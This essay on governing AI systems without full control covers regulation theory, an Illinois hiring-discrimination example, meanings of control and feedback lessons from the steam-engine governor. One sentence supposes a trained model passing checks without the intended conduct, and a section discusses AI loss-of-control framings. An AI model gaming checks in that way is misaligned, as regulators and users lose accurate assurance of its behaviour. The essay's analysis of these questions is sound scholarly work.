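# Governing AI systems without full control of their behaviour

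## Who governs what: rules, companies and trained systems

Governing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means making and enforcing rules about what the system may do, or about the people who build and use it. Governing authorities, the public bodies that can bind others by law, do this work. Legislatures pass statutes, agencies write and enforce detailed rules, and courts settle disputes about what the rules require. Hardly any of these bodies build AI systems themselves. Companies build them, and according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* (2026), only a handful of actors have trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day. Far more businesses, schools and public offices use models for their own purposes.

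A rule about AI therefore passes through several parties before it affects what a system does. The last step is unusual because it depends on software whose behaviour nobody wrote down in advance. Behaviour here means the system's outputs and actions, as distinct from how it was made and how it works internally.

### What counts as regulation

Scholars call most of this activity regulation but rarely define the word. In *What is regulation?*, Koop and Lodge (2015) reviewed the twenty most-cited articles in each of six social-science disciplines and found very few explicit definitions. They did find a shared picture of the typical case, in which a public body deliberately sets binding standards for the economic activities of private firms, monitors the firms and punishes breaches.

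One of two definitions of regulation used in several disciplines comes from the sociologist Philip Selznick, who in 1985 described it as "sustained and focused control" that a public agency exercises over activities a community values. The condition that the community values the activity distinguishes regulation from prohibition. States regulate lending, driving and hiring because people want these activities to continue with less harm, whereas they forbid burglary.

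The legal scholar Julia Black (2002), in *Critical Reflections on Regulation*, defined regulation as a "sustained and focused attempt" to change how others behave. The attempt has to follow set standards or serve a set purpose, and whoever makes it must have at least a broad idea of the result they want. She dropped the earlier requirement for a public agency, so a trade body that polices its members can count. She also replaced "control" with "attempt", arguing that if a definition requires success, nobody can tell whether a scheme is regulation until they have checked whether it works. Under her definition, a scheme that fails is still regulation, though ineffective.

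If control means the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, a legislature may lack control over AI systems that their own makers cannot fully predict. On a strict reading of Selznick, who defines regulation as a form of control, the legislature would then not be regulating those systems. Under Black's definition it would be, because a sustained and focused attempt is enough. But the difference is only one of vocabulary, since an attempt to prevent discrimination may still prevent none.

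A model cannot pay a fine or be deterred by one, so the "others" that regulation addresses are mostly the entities that develop and apply AI. *Regulatory Alternatives for AI* (Clarke, 2019) places regulation a layer above individual artefacts and systems and has it reach them mostly through these entities, as most AI law does.

### From the statute to the output

The legislature decides what a rule is for and who must follow it. It has to do this in general words, often years before the systems exist. An agency then decides what will count as compliance: what a company must disclose, test or keep on file, and whom to investigate. The agency may end up enforcing what is easy to check instead of what the statute was meant to achieve. An inspector can confirm in minutes that an employer posted a notice about its software, but may need months to find out whether the software treats applicants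 fairly. Coglianese and Crum add in *Leashes, not guardrails* that regulators work by generalising, which requires a fairly stable class of products with fairly well-understood faults. But AI systems differ widely from one another and change quickly.

The developer decides what to build and what to optimise. Legal terms have to be turned into numbers at this stage, and "unlawful discrimination" has no direct numerical equivalent. Engineers instead choose a measurable gap between groups and try to keep it small while also optimising for accuracy, cost and speed. Training then produces a model whose behaviour nobody decides in the ordinary sense, and which is only loosely tied to what the developer intended.

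The business that uses a model decides what it is for. A general-purpose model may be used to sort job applications or draft letters to tenants, and its developer may never learn which. The business seldom knows what data the model was trained on. The harm that the legislature had in mind happens when the model produces a particular output, such as one applicant's score, and this is the step furthest from the legislature.

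### Trained and programmed systems

An ordinary payroll program follows the instructions its programmers wrote. If it deducts too much tax, someone can find and correct the faulty line, and an inspector could in principle read it too.

Most current AI instead uses neural networks, which consist of millions or billions of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers that pass signals forward. The developer chooses the example data, the amount of computing power and an objective, or loss function, which is a formula that scores how far an output is from the desired one. During training, the computer runs examples through the network, calculates the loss, adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Developers write the code for this process, but the process itself sets the numbers that determine the network's behaviour.

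Coglianese and Crum write that small choices, such as file types and how developers shuffle the data and split it for training, may substantially change what the finished system produces. Developers also refine models after they are first trained. The second International AI Safety Report, quoted in the law-blog post *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this "post-training". A model may therefore change within months of an agency examining it.

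Developers can change the training data, retrain the system, test the results and block some outputs with ordinary code. But retraining mostly makes a behaviour more or less likely, and there is usually no single line of code they can delete to remove it.

### Agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files, running programs or sending messages, each depending on the result of the last. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that employers already use agents to score and reject job applications before any person reads them.

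Longer chains of action widen the gap between instruction and result, partly because errors accumulate. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of being what the user would have wanted, and the steps are independent, ten steps all go right about 90 per cent of the time and a hundred steps about 37 per cent. Independence is a crude assumption, because agents can catch and repair some of their own mistakes, and an early misreading of the task can spoil everything after it. The gap also widens because a one-sentence instruction cannot cover a hundred choices. The agent's training settles most of them, and the user may see only the end product.

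The chains have grown longer quickly. In early 2026 the same safety report found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By December agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Command and control

Many people think of regulation as what scholars call command and control, in which the state sets legal rules and punishes those who break them, often through the criminal law. Black identifies four assumptions behind this view: the state is able to command, only the state commands, causes lead simply to effects, and policy proceeds directly from drafting to implementation.

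Critics have charged this kind of regulation with four failures, which Black lists:

- Instrument failure: laws with sanctions attached are the wrong tool for the problem, or too crude a one.
- Knowledge failure: government does not know enough to identify causes, design a fitting remedy or spot who is breaking the rule.
- Implementation failure: those responsible for putting the rule into practice do it inadequately.
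- Motivation failure: firms are not inclined enough to comply, or officials are not moved enough to regulate in the public interest. The second half includes capture, where an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees.

Black warns that many discussions of command and control set up a straw man, and that how closely real schemes match it is an empirical question. The list is still a useful set of questions to ask about any rule.

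Black describes a line of thought on which no single actor has all the knowledge that a solution needs. This is a deeper form of knowledge failure than the familiar complaint that industry knows things government doesn't, which is met by making industry disclose them, and it bears directly on trained systems. A developer knows how it trained a hiring model, and an employer knows the job and the applicants, but quite possibly neither can explain why one candidate scored 41 and another 78. In that case, a duty to disclose will not produce the explanation. Either company can still measure results across many candidates, so it matters a good deal whether the law allows or requires them to do so.

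### A hiring model under a discrimination rule

When an employer buys a model to score job applicants, a law against racial discrimination in hiring can restrict either the information the model uses or the effects of using it. The Illinois legislature moved from the first approach towards the second. As filed in February 2023, its bill would have stopped employers that use predictive analytics from rejecting an applicant by considering race, or a zip code (the American postcode) as a stand-in for race. A different version became law in August 2024. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 3773*, an employer now commits a civil rights violation by using AI that has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination on the basis of a protected class, in recruitment and hiring among other decisions. The law still bans using zip codes as a stand-in and requires employers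 to give notice that they are using AI.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. In May the Illinois Department of Human Rights announced proposed rules on when and how employers must give that notice (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026). In June the department postponed them without setting a new date, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026). This is a mild and ordinary implementation failure, in which the statutory duties still apply but no official rule describes how employers should give the notice.

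Federal law is less settled. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected class, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has guidelines on such liability. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that these guidelines are unconstitutional because they disregard the employer's likely intent. The opinion binds only the EEOC. It is not a court ruling and does not change the statute. By October a proposal to withdraw the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

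The EEOC is also moving to end a requirement, dating from 1966, that larger employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff by job category. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 for the change in July, calling the data unnecessary for enforcement and the burden substantial. The change would leave the commission with fewer figures that might reveal skewed hiring.

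Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 equally qualified people apply, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. In group A, 400 live in the north of the city and 100 in the south. In group B, 100 live in the north and 400 in the south. The developer trains the model on the employer's past hiring decisions, from years when managers favoured group A, and conscientiously deletes the column for race. The training data still link northern postcodes with getting hired. The finished model recommends 60 per cent of northern applicants and 20 per cent of southern ones. Group A therefore receives 240 + 20 = 260 recommendations, or 52 per cent of its applicants, and group B receives 60 + 80 = 140, or 28 per cent.

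The model's inputs do not include race, but an Illinois employer that followed its hiring recommendations would very probably still be breaking the law. Nobody at either company meant to break it, so this is not a motivation failure, and the statute is clear enough about the result it forbids.

Deleting the postcode as well may narrow the gap without closing it, since the applicant's school or commuting distance can carry much of the same information. Coglianese and Crum describe a similar problem with sex at Amazon, which abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm that disproportionately recommended men. The company had trained it on historical data in which the large majority of applicants were men. Coglianese and Crum also argue that a strict ban on racial variables can backfire. The developer in the example can calculate the figures of 52 and 28 per cent only if it knows which group each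 applicant belongs to, and a company that is not allowed to use that information cannot find the bias it is supposed to remove.

The gap between the two groups' recommendation rates also depends on who applies and where they live. The same model, unchanged, would recommend 40 per cent of each group in a city where the two groups each make up half of every district. A developer selling to employers in both cities therefore cannot establish before the sale that its product is lawful.

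Colorado's new rules, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, make it harder for employers to argue, as many would, that the model only advises and a recruiter decides. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text: if a system scores or ranks a person and the employer reviews the output before or during the decision, the law presumes that the output materially influenced it. The employer can rebut this presumption but, on Staney's reading, needs evidence of what else the recruiter looked at, how much time the recruiter had, and whether the recruiter had authority to disagree. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that courts are letting claims against vendors proceed, but that the employer remains responsible for the outcome.

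## Whether governing requires control

In the hiring example the legislature, the developer and the employer all influence how the model scores applicants, but none of them decides any particular score. It is easy to conclude that nobody can govern such a system. The argument runs like this:

1. To govern something is to make it behave as the governing authority wants.
2. Making a thing behave as one wants requires control over it.
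3. Nobody has control over advanced AI systems, not even the companies that train them.
4. So nobody can govern advanced AI systems.

The opening line is too strict as a definition of governing. Black's definition of regulation requires only an attempt, and *Steering*, by the German sociologist Renate Mayntz, treats political steering in the same way. Steering involves a public authority using instruments such as law on a target to pursue a policy goal, whether or not the authority reaches it. But people who doubt that AI is governable doubt that such attempts will work, so it is fairer to read "govern" as "govern effectively". Even then, an authority's goal is usually an outcome, such as few unfair rejections, and making one piece of software behave in a certain way is only a means to it.

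The other two premises both depend on the word "control", and the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in each.

### Four meanings of control

Applied to the hiring model, "control" could mean any of these:

- Dictating each action: someone decides what score every applicant gets.
- Keeping behaviour within bounds: nobody decides the scores, but the recommendation rates for two groups never differ by more than a set amount.
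- Being able to stop or reverse it: the employer can switch the model off and reopen the applications it rejected.
- Getting the outcome one wants: the employer hires qualified people whatever their race.

Having one of these does not guarantee having the others. A payroll program with the wrong tax rate does exactly what its programmers dictated but gets everyone's pay wrong. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) cites a worse case from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Someone in a self-driving car on a highway tells it to stop, and the car obeys at once and causes a major crash. Even being able to stop a system does not guarantee being able to reverse its effects. An employer can switch off a hiring model in a minute, but by then the people it rejected last spring may have taken other jobs.

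Nobody controls advanced AI systems in the sense of dictating each action, because training leaves most of those actions unspecified. But control can also mean being able to stop a system, and a company that runs a model only on its own servers can ordinarily switch it off. It can also mean keeping behaviour within bounds, which developers often manage but sometimes don't.

The claim that making a thing behave requires control is close to a tautology if "control" means getting the desired outcome, but it is false if "control" means dictating each action, since parents and generals get people to behave without doing that. The argument shifts from one meaning to the other. A defender could repair it by showing that nobody can get the outcome without the power to dictate, or at least limit, what the system does. Most of the real disagreement is about whether this is true.

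### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think governing does not require control. They complain that writers on AI loss of control rarely define control, and they define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wins a fair lottery does not control the draw, because nobody could repeat the win reliably.

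On this account, an "entity" sets a goal and a "system" is whatever the entity uses to reach it. The two can overlap. For example, the United States government set the goal of putting a man on the moon and was also part of the system, along with companies and up to 400,000 workers at the programme's height.

Chin and colleagues list four requirements for being in control, and a delivery company, their own running example, shows what each involves:

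- Setting and resetting goals. When bad weather closes a road, the company has to send the goods another way, delay them or cancel the delivery.
- A working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, over and over.
- Requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to match the disturbances that come up.
- Sufficient goal alignment. The drivers' goals have to fit the company's wherever the two meet. A driver who also wants to learn the guitar after work is no concern of the company's.

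A delivery company sets routes and may offer drivers a bonus for hitting a target, but it does not decide how each driver handles the truck or unloads the parcels. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog moves the flock without directing each sheep.

Chin and colleagues formalise this by defining f(g, s) as "yes" when g is a plausible goal and the system s would reliably bring it about. An entity controls g if it has available some system s for which f(g, s) is "yes". It can control g without controlling h, even where h is a sub-goal of g. By the same reasoning, a state could control the rate of discriminatory hiring without controlling what any model has learned about postcodes, provided that its tests, inspections and penalties brought the rate down.

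Controlling AI systems doesn't guarantee that people can still govern. Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. They mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Even if each program did exactly what its user asked, the courts would still lose some of their ability to decide cases.

Delivery companies and shepherds only need to manage the total number of failures, because one late parcel or one straying sheep does little harm. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in every million requests and receives 100 million requests a day. It then gives 100 harmful answers a day. If each one misquotes a refund policy, a regulator can order compensation and press for a lower rate. But if they give real help to somebody building a weapon, even one is intolerable. Preventing harms of that kind comes close to requiring a bound on every action, so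 the repaired argument has some force there.

The definition is also weak because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so an authority can count as in control by setting a less demanding goal. Illinois could quite possibly get every employer to post its notice and still not be in control of discrimination. Saying that an authority is "in control" is therefore worth little without naming the goal.

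### Degrees of control, and whose

Chin and colleagues argue that no one can have absolute control. No goal is certain, no control loop runs without failures, no system can respond to every disturbance, and any entity that works through other people gives them some power. Chin and colleagues also treat control as relative to who is supposed to have it and at what level. For example, a company that has lost track of one truck may still be in control of its deliveries, even though the customer waiting for that truck has no control.

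Nyholm adds that control can be more or less direct and more or less robust. A driver steers a car directly, while a passenger steers it indirectly by instructing a chauffeur. A skilled driver's control is more robust than a poor driver's because it holds in bad weather and when the driver is tired. Nyholm also breaks control into parts: whether a thing behaves as a person wishes, and whether that person understands it and can monitor it, intervene in it, and change or stop it. Different people may hold different parts. The hiring model's developer can retrain it, the employer can see whom it rejects and can stop using it, and perhaps nobody fully understands it.

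Public authorities divide control among themselves too. Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* describes any control system as a standard, a way of monitoring, and a way of correcting departures from the standard. In the United States, one agency often has all three. In most other rich countries, legislatures write the rules, departments, agencies and private bodies monitor compliance, and courts keep the power to punish. So a government as a whole may have control over a goal even when no single part of it does.

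### Actors who govern themselves

A body of social theory, developed to explain people and organisations rather than machines, is much less hopeful about control. In *Decentring Regulation*, Black (2001) assembled it from the work of many writers, conceding that probably none of them holds all of it. On this view, regulation fails partly because of the "inherent ungovernability of social actors, systems, and networks".

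The actors are autonomous in the sense that they would go on developing and acting in their own way if nobody intervened. What a regulator oversees is therefore always changing. Its rules will have unintended effects, and the way it treats firms can change how willing they are to comply. No single actor can dominate the process, because the autonomy of the others prevents it. Black points out that this also counts against theories of regulatory capture, since industry faces the same obstacle as the state. Because actors already regulate themselves, a government acting at a distance has to use that capacity.

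Black leaves open why those being governed are so hard to govern, but cites Mayntz for the view that identifiable actors cause the difficulty by using their resources to resist. Studies of failed reforms in the 1970s drew attention to strong actors who could resist a policy or subvert its purpose, and to the difference between a field of scattered households and one of large firms and unions. Large firms can negotiate with a ministry and organise against it, whereas households can hardly negotiate with it. On Mayntz's account, governability varies from field to field, and an investigator can find out who resisted and how.

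The legal theorist Gunther Teubner gave a more radical explanation, building on Niklas Luhmann's theory of society. As Scott explains it, law, politics and the economy are separate systems, each of which takes in information about outside events but processes it only by its own norms. Law sorts everything into legal and illegal. If a legislature attaches criminal penalties to a regulatory rule to stop some practice, the courts will apply the ordinary principles of criminal law, such as proof of intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt, whether or not this serves the legislature's purpose.

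Teubner's "regulatory trilemma" follows from this. When law intervenes in another system, it may have no effect, it may damage that system by imposing too many legal requirements, or it may damage itself by taking on problems that its own norms cannot handle. Scott illustrates the last two with a utility industry whose regulator settles most matters by negotiation. New firms enter, the consensus breaks down, and disputes go to court. Judges then decide them on general principles of contract or administrative law that have little to do with the sector's needs, and private law may fragment as judges apply it to questions it was not designed to answer.

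A rule requiring a full explanation of every hiring score could go wrong in three ways. Vendors might attach the same boilerplate to every score. Employers might abandon software that had been improving their decisions. Courts might have to rule on what counts as an explanation of a neural network, and produce case law that no one can follow.

How much this proves depends on how one reads it. Black reports that attempts to act directly on another system *will* end in one of the three failures, whereas Scott speaks of problems that *can* arise, and notes that contract law and market exchange fit each other reasonably well. The weaker reading is easier to believe, because plenty of rules work. Teubner himself recommended indirect methods, which he called "control of self-regulation", such as setting procedures and letting firms decide the substance. Scott remarks that the theory is extremely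 hard to sell as a policy tool because it can explain or predict so little about a particular intervention. Mayntz's account seems the more useful of the two, since it at least identifies who is obstructing the intervention.

Chin and colleagues reply to a recent theory of the same family, according to which outsiders can only "perturb" a social system and never control it. They observe that the alternatives to control that it recommends, such as watching how a system works and shaping its conditions, look much like indirect control. The disagreement is partly about emphasis, but they argue that refusing to call these methods control leaves no way to distinguish an authority that can steer something towards its goals from one that cannot.

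### What carries over to software

Mayntz's point about organised resistance does not carry over simply to AI systems, but it applies fully to the companies that develop them. The developer of a hiring model may belong to a trade association, hire lobbyists and resent inspections, while the model does none of these things. The same distinction applies to attitudes to compliance. A trained system can still defeat the purpose of a rule without any motive like a firm's, for instance if its training rewarded answers that pass a check rather than the conduct the check was meant to ensure.

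Legal indifference carries over almost literally. Passing a statute changes nothing in a model until somebody retrains, filters, restricts or withdraws it.

Teubner's deeper claim, that no system can act directly on another, does not hold for software. Engineers can alter a model's internal numbers, restore last month's version, or run the same model on ten thousand test applications and compare the results. No ministry can do these things to a bank. In these respects a model is more open to outside control than the organisations the theory describes, although a change to it may not have the effect the engineers intended.

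Damage to the regulating system depends on the limits of courts and agencies, not on whether the trouble comes from people or machines. If anything, automated filings make overload more likely because they are cheap to produce.

### Four test cases

The owner of a dog on a leash dictates almost nothing the dog does but can stop most of it with a pull. The leash sets a firm limit on distance. It keeps the dog from running into the road, but not from biting a passer-by who comes within two metres. A limit prevents a harm only if the harm depends on the thing being limited. For biting, the dog's training matters more than the leash, and so does the owner's strength if the dog is big.

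The British government sets the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 per cent, which the Bank pursues mainly through one interest rate, without dictating any shop's prices. Inflation passed 11 per cent in October 2022 and was back at 2 per cent in May 2024, after the Bank had raised its rate from 0.1 to 5.25 per cent. The Bank had plainly lost control of inflation from month to month. One could say that it kept control over several years, but energy prices, which had caused much of the rise, fell over the same period, and a sceptic will say that inflation would have come down anyway. Under Chin and colleagues' condition about foregone conclusions, hitting a target shows control only to the extent that the target would otherwise have been missed. That is often hard to establish, both for central banks and for AI regulators.

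Employers govern employees without fully controlling them. They set tasks, watch results and can dismiss people, but they cannot dictate every movement and would often do worse if they tried. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control of a higher goal may require giving up some control lower down. Knowledge workers, for example, need room to find the best solution. The law accommodates this by commonly holding an employer liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, whether or not the employer controlled the particular act.

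The comparison with employees is weaker when software replaces them, because copies of a program all make the same mistake, unlike people. A manager who was in control of the employees may therefore not be in control of the software. Suppose that each of 500 drivers has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong on any day, independently of the others. About five go wrong each day, which the company can handle. Now suppose that 500 trucks run identical software that fails in thick fog, and that fog comes on one day in a hundred. The average is still five failures a day, but all 500 trucks fail on the foggy day and none fail on the other 99.

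When a developer releases a model's weights, the internal numbers that training sets, anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it. The developer can then no longer stop the model, limit it or recall the copies. Users gain the control that the developer gives up, so whether control has been lost depends on whose control is meant. A governing authority keeps some influence over outcomes wherever the harm passes through a party it can find. For example, an Illinois employer that uses a downloaded model to reject applicants is as liable as one that rents a model from a vendor. The authority has far less influence over an anonymous person who secretly uses the same weights to write malicious software, however control is defined.

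### Whether control was ever there, and whether it is good

In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward A. Lee argues that we are not losing control of technology, because "we never had control". He calls the belief that technology results from deliberate design "digital creationism". In his view, engineers are more like sources of mutation in an evolutionary process, and their decisions shape the result less than the tools they inherit and the culture that takes up their products. Lee quotes the French philosopher Alain, who observed that builders of Breton fishing boats copy the boats that come back, so in a sense the sea designs them. Lee also asks who "we" are, since 7.8 billion people do not collectively control anything. In *Are We In Control?* (2024), he adds that even if every design decision were ethical, this would give little assurance about the outcome.

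Lee thinks privacy laws have done little for privacy because they target companies and engineers, while users keep choosing to give their data away. He concludes that laws that educate the public might do as much as laws that restrict producers. He offers no measurements, and weak enforcement could also explain the failure. He still does not recommend giving up on regulation, because he thinks gentle nudging can redirect even a large system that is slow to change course.

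That image is hard to reconcile with the claim that there was never any control. If nudges reliably bring the ship to a chosen port, whoever does the nudging controls its destination in Chin and colleagues' sense. If the nudges are not reliable, it is unclear why they should reassure anyone. Lee's claim is more plausible for humanity as a whole, which has no settled way of choosing a port. But people can lose a degree of control over particular goals without ever having had full control of anything.

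Nyholm questions whether control is always worth having. People widely admire self-control, even for its own sake, but controlling another adult is usually wrong, and slavery is the extreme case. He doubts that robots could become persons, but thinks complete control over a very humanlike one might still be objectionable because of what it symbolises. Lacking that control might be unsafe, so he suggests not building such robots without a strong reason. When a company or hospital uses AI as an extension of its own work, he would count keeping the AI under control as a kind of organisational self-control, and a virtue.

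Much of the difficulty comes from the word "complete", because employers and teachers exercise considerable control over other people without wronging them, so long as they stay within their role. An employer may check an employee's work but should not interfere with the employee's religion. Nyholm's point still applies to governing AI, because the law works mostly through the people who build and use AI systems. A state that tried to dictate every action of the software would also have to dictate a great deal to those people. That is a reason to prefer limits on behaviour and checks on outcomes, even where the state could dictate every action.

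## The steam-engine governor and what feedback can do

A governing authority uses feedback when it measures a result, compares it with a target and acts on the difference. Engineers worked out the theory of feedback by working with machines. Their standard example is the centrifugal governor, which has kept steam engines at a nearly constant speed since the late 1780s without any information about why the speed changed.

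### How the governor works

A steam engine in a mill turns a shaft, and a valve sets how much steam reaches the engine. The governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which hang from a spindle that the shaft turns. The faster the spindle turns, the further the balls swing outwards and upwards. Rods link the arms to a collar that slides along the spindle, and the collar adjusts the valve.

Suppose the miller starts a second pair of millstones. The extra load slows the engine, so the balls sink, the collar moves with them and the valve opens further. More steam comes in and the engine speeds up, which lifts the balls and begins to close the valve again, until the engine's speed settles. If the miller then stops the second pair of stones, the engine speeds up, the balls rise and the valve closes.

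None of these steps depends on the millstones. If the fire burns low and the steam pressure drops, the engine slows, the balls sink and the valve opens in the same way. Because the governor responds only to speed, it also counteracts changes in speed whose causes its designer never thought of. This makes feedback attractive to anyone who has to govern a system whose inner workings they cannot see.

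The governor does rely on one fact about the engine, that more steam makes it go faster. If someone connected the rods backwards, so that rising balls opened the valve, a small increase in speed would let in more steam and raise the speed again until something broke. Similarly, a governing authority can act on a harm without being able to explain it, but it has to know whether its measures will increase or reduce the harm, which isn't always obvious. Coglianese and Crum fear, for example, that a ban on racial variables would stop developers from finding the bias they are supposed to remove, in which case the ban would work against its own purpose.

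Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton took the device from flour mills. According to Bissell's *History of automatic control*, Boulton saw a spinning pendulum controlling machinery at the Albion Mill in London, and the firm did not try to patent the idea, which Thomas Mead had essentially patented already. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell explained mathematically when such devices work and when they fail in *On Governors* (1868), which the mathematician Norbert Wiener called the first significant paper on feedback mechanisms in *Cybernetics* (1948). Wiener named the field of control and communication after *kybernetes*, the Greek word for a steersman, which is also the origin of "governor", by way of Latin. The physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the same Greek root for the science of government, according to the Open University's *Machines, minds and computers*. The shared root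 suggests that people have long compared ruling with steering, but it is not evidence that the comparison is sound.

### Three parts of a regulatory regime

Scott finds a standard, monitoring and correction in any control system. These three parts come from *The Government of Risk* (2001), where Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin call them standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour modification. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) points out that this division draws attention to what regulators do in practice as well as to the written rules. In the steam engine, the weight of the balls and the lengths of the rods set the standard, the swing of the balls gathers the information, and the valve modifies the behaviour.

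A regulator could treat the hiring model from the earlier example in the same way. It might set a standard that recommendation rates for two groups differ by at most five percentage points, then collect figures from the employer and find rates of 52 and 28 per cent. It would order the employer to fix the model or stop using it, and then measure again. The regulator could do all this without knowing that the model had learned to favour northern postcodes.

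The parts are less tightly connected in a government than in an engine. In the engine, a few pieces of metal connect the balls to the valve, so the valve almost always responds when the balls move. In regulation, any of the three parts may be weak or cut off from the others. Scott, in *A Meta-Regulatory Turn?*, notes that agencies with limited means enforce selectively, and that the standard a rule can state may be a poor match for the desired outcome. The American plan to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of employees would remove part of the information-gathering while leaving the standard in place. In frontier AI, the information is often gathered but the power to act on it is missing. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that independent evaluators can examine a developer's systems and issue warnings but cannot stop anything.

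Wiener describes a railway signalman who sets signals and switches by pulling levers. He cannot assume that they moved as intended, because a switch may have frozen or snow may have bent a signal arm. The railway therefore fits each one with a telltale that sends its actual position back to the tower. Similarly, a legislature that passes a statute and regards the matter as settled does not know whether the statute has worked.

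The comparison also leaves out politics. Mill owners could agree on the right speed for an engine, but people disagree about how much unfairness or danger to accept in exchange for useful software, and feedback cannot settle that disagreement. Firms and trained models may also change their behaviour because someone is measuring them, which an engine does not do.

### The error that remains

When an engine has to drive a second pair of millstones, Watt's governor does not fully restore its speed. The valve has to stay wider open than before, which it does only if the governor's balls stay lower, and they stay lower only if the engine keeps running a little slow. In Maxwell's equation, the final speed is V + (P − R)/F, where V is the intended speed, P the driving power, R the resistance and F the strength of the governor's response. A larger F makes the error smaller but never removes it.

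A governor can still greatly reduce the drop in speed caused by an extra load. In the steam-engine model from Lund University's *Automatic Control, Basic Course, Lecture 4* (2018), an extra load lowers the speed of an ungoverned engine by the load divided by D, a measure of friction. A governor of strength K changes the divisor to D + K. If D is 1 and K is 9, the governor reduces a drop of 20 revolutions a minute to 2.

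The regulatory equivalent needs only simple arithmetic. Let x be the amount by which some harm exceeds its target. In each period new products and new uses add an amount a, and the regulator removes a share k of whatever excess it finds:

next x = x + a − kx

The excess, x, stops changing when the amount the regulator removes, kx, equals the amount that arrives, a, so x = a/k. With a = 2 and k = 0.5, an excess that starts at zero goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and settles at 4. Doubling k to 1 halves the remaining excess to 2. An agency that works in proportion to the problem stops working when the problem disappears. If its inspectors only follow up complaints, for example, they will stop visiting when the complaints stop, and the harm will start to grow again.

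Maxwell preferred to call devices like Watt's "moderators". He reserved "governor" for a design with an extra moving part that keeps adding resistance while the engine runs too fast and keeps removing it while the engine runs too slow. This part can stop moving only when the engine runs at the intended speed. In the regulatory example, the agency could add a standing measure and strengthen it each period by a tenth of the current excess. Starting from 4, the excess then falls to about zero in ten periods, by which time the standing measure removes about 2 per period, as much as arrives. A law could work similarly by tightening a limit every year that an industry misses its target and leaving it tight afterwards.

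### Delay

Maxwell found that making a regulator respond more strongly works only up to a limit, beyond which the engine's speed swings more and more violently. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable power. As he increased the power, the regulation became faster, until the governor began what Maxwell calls "a dancing motion" and the main shaft jerked. Maxwell's remedy was to damp the movement, for instance by hanging a weight in a thick liquid.

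Wiener says feedback fails when corrections are both delayed and too abrupt. A ship's steering engine that reacts late and hard will push the rudder past its mark, then back even further, until the mechanism breaks down. He compares this with a patient whose cerebellum is damaged. When offered a cigarette, the patient swings a hand past it, then back past it the other way, and never manages to pick it up.

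To isolate the effect of delay, suppose that nothing new adds to the harm and that the regulator acts on figures from d periods ago:

next x = current x − k × (x of d periods ago)

Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, quotes the exact condition for such a loop to settle at zero, which in this notation is that k must lie between 0 and 2 cos(dπ/(2d + 1)). The upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one period and about 0.618 with a delay of two. Now let an excess of 10 appear suddenly, after a time when the figures showed none, and let the regulator respond with k = 0.8:

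| Period | No delay | Delay of 1 | Delay of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | −7.6 | −6 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.8 | −14 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.3 | −15.6 |
| 7 | 0 | 5.5 | −10.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0 | −1.5 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 0 | −3.8 | 21.5 |

Without delay, the problem is nearly gone after two periods. With a delay of one period, x swings above and below zero, but the swings gradually die down. With a delay of two, the regulator is still acting on a reading of 10 after the true figure has dropped to 2 and then to −6. A negative x means that the regulator has gone too far, for instance by scaring employers away from useful software. The swings keep growing, and by period 15 the figure is −32.

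A gentler response works better with the same two-period delay. At k = 0.3, the excess dips to −2.6 and then settles. But when new harm keeps arriving, a gentler response leaves a larger lasting error, because that error is still a/k. If a is 2 and the delay is two periods, k has to stay below 0.618 for the excess to settle, so the error cannot go below about 3.2. Without the delay, k could approach 2 and the error could approach 1.

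These equations illustrate a mechanism but aren't based on measurements of any real agency. Nobody knows k or d for the Illinois Department of Human Rights, and no single number measures the harm from hiring software. Officials can also use judgement instead of applying a fixed multiplier, for example by holding back when they see that their figures are old.

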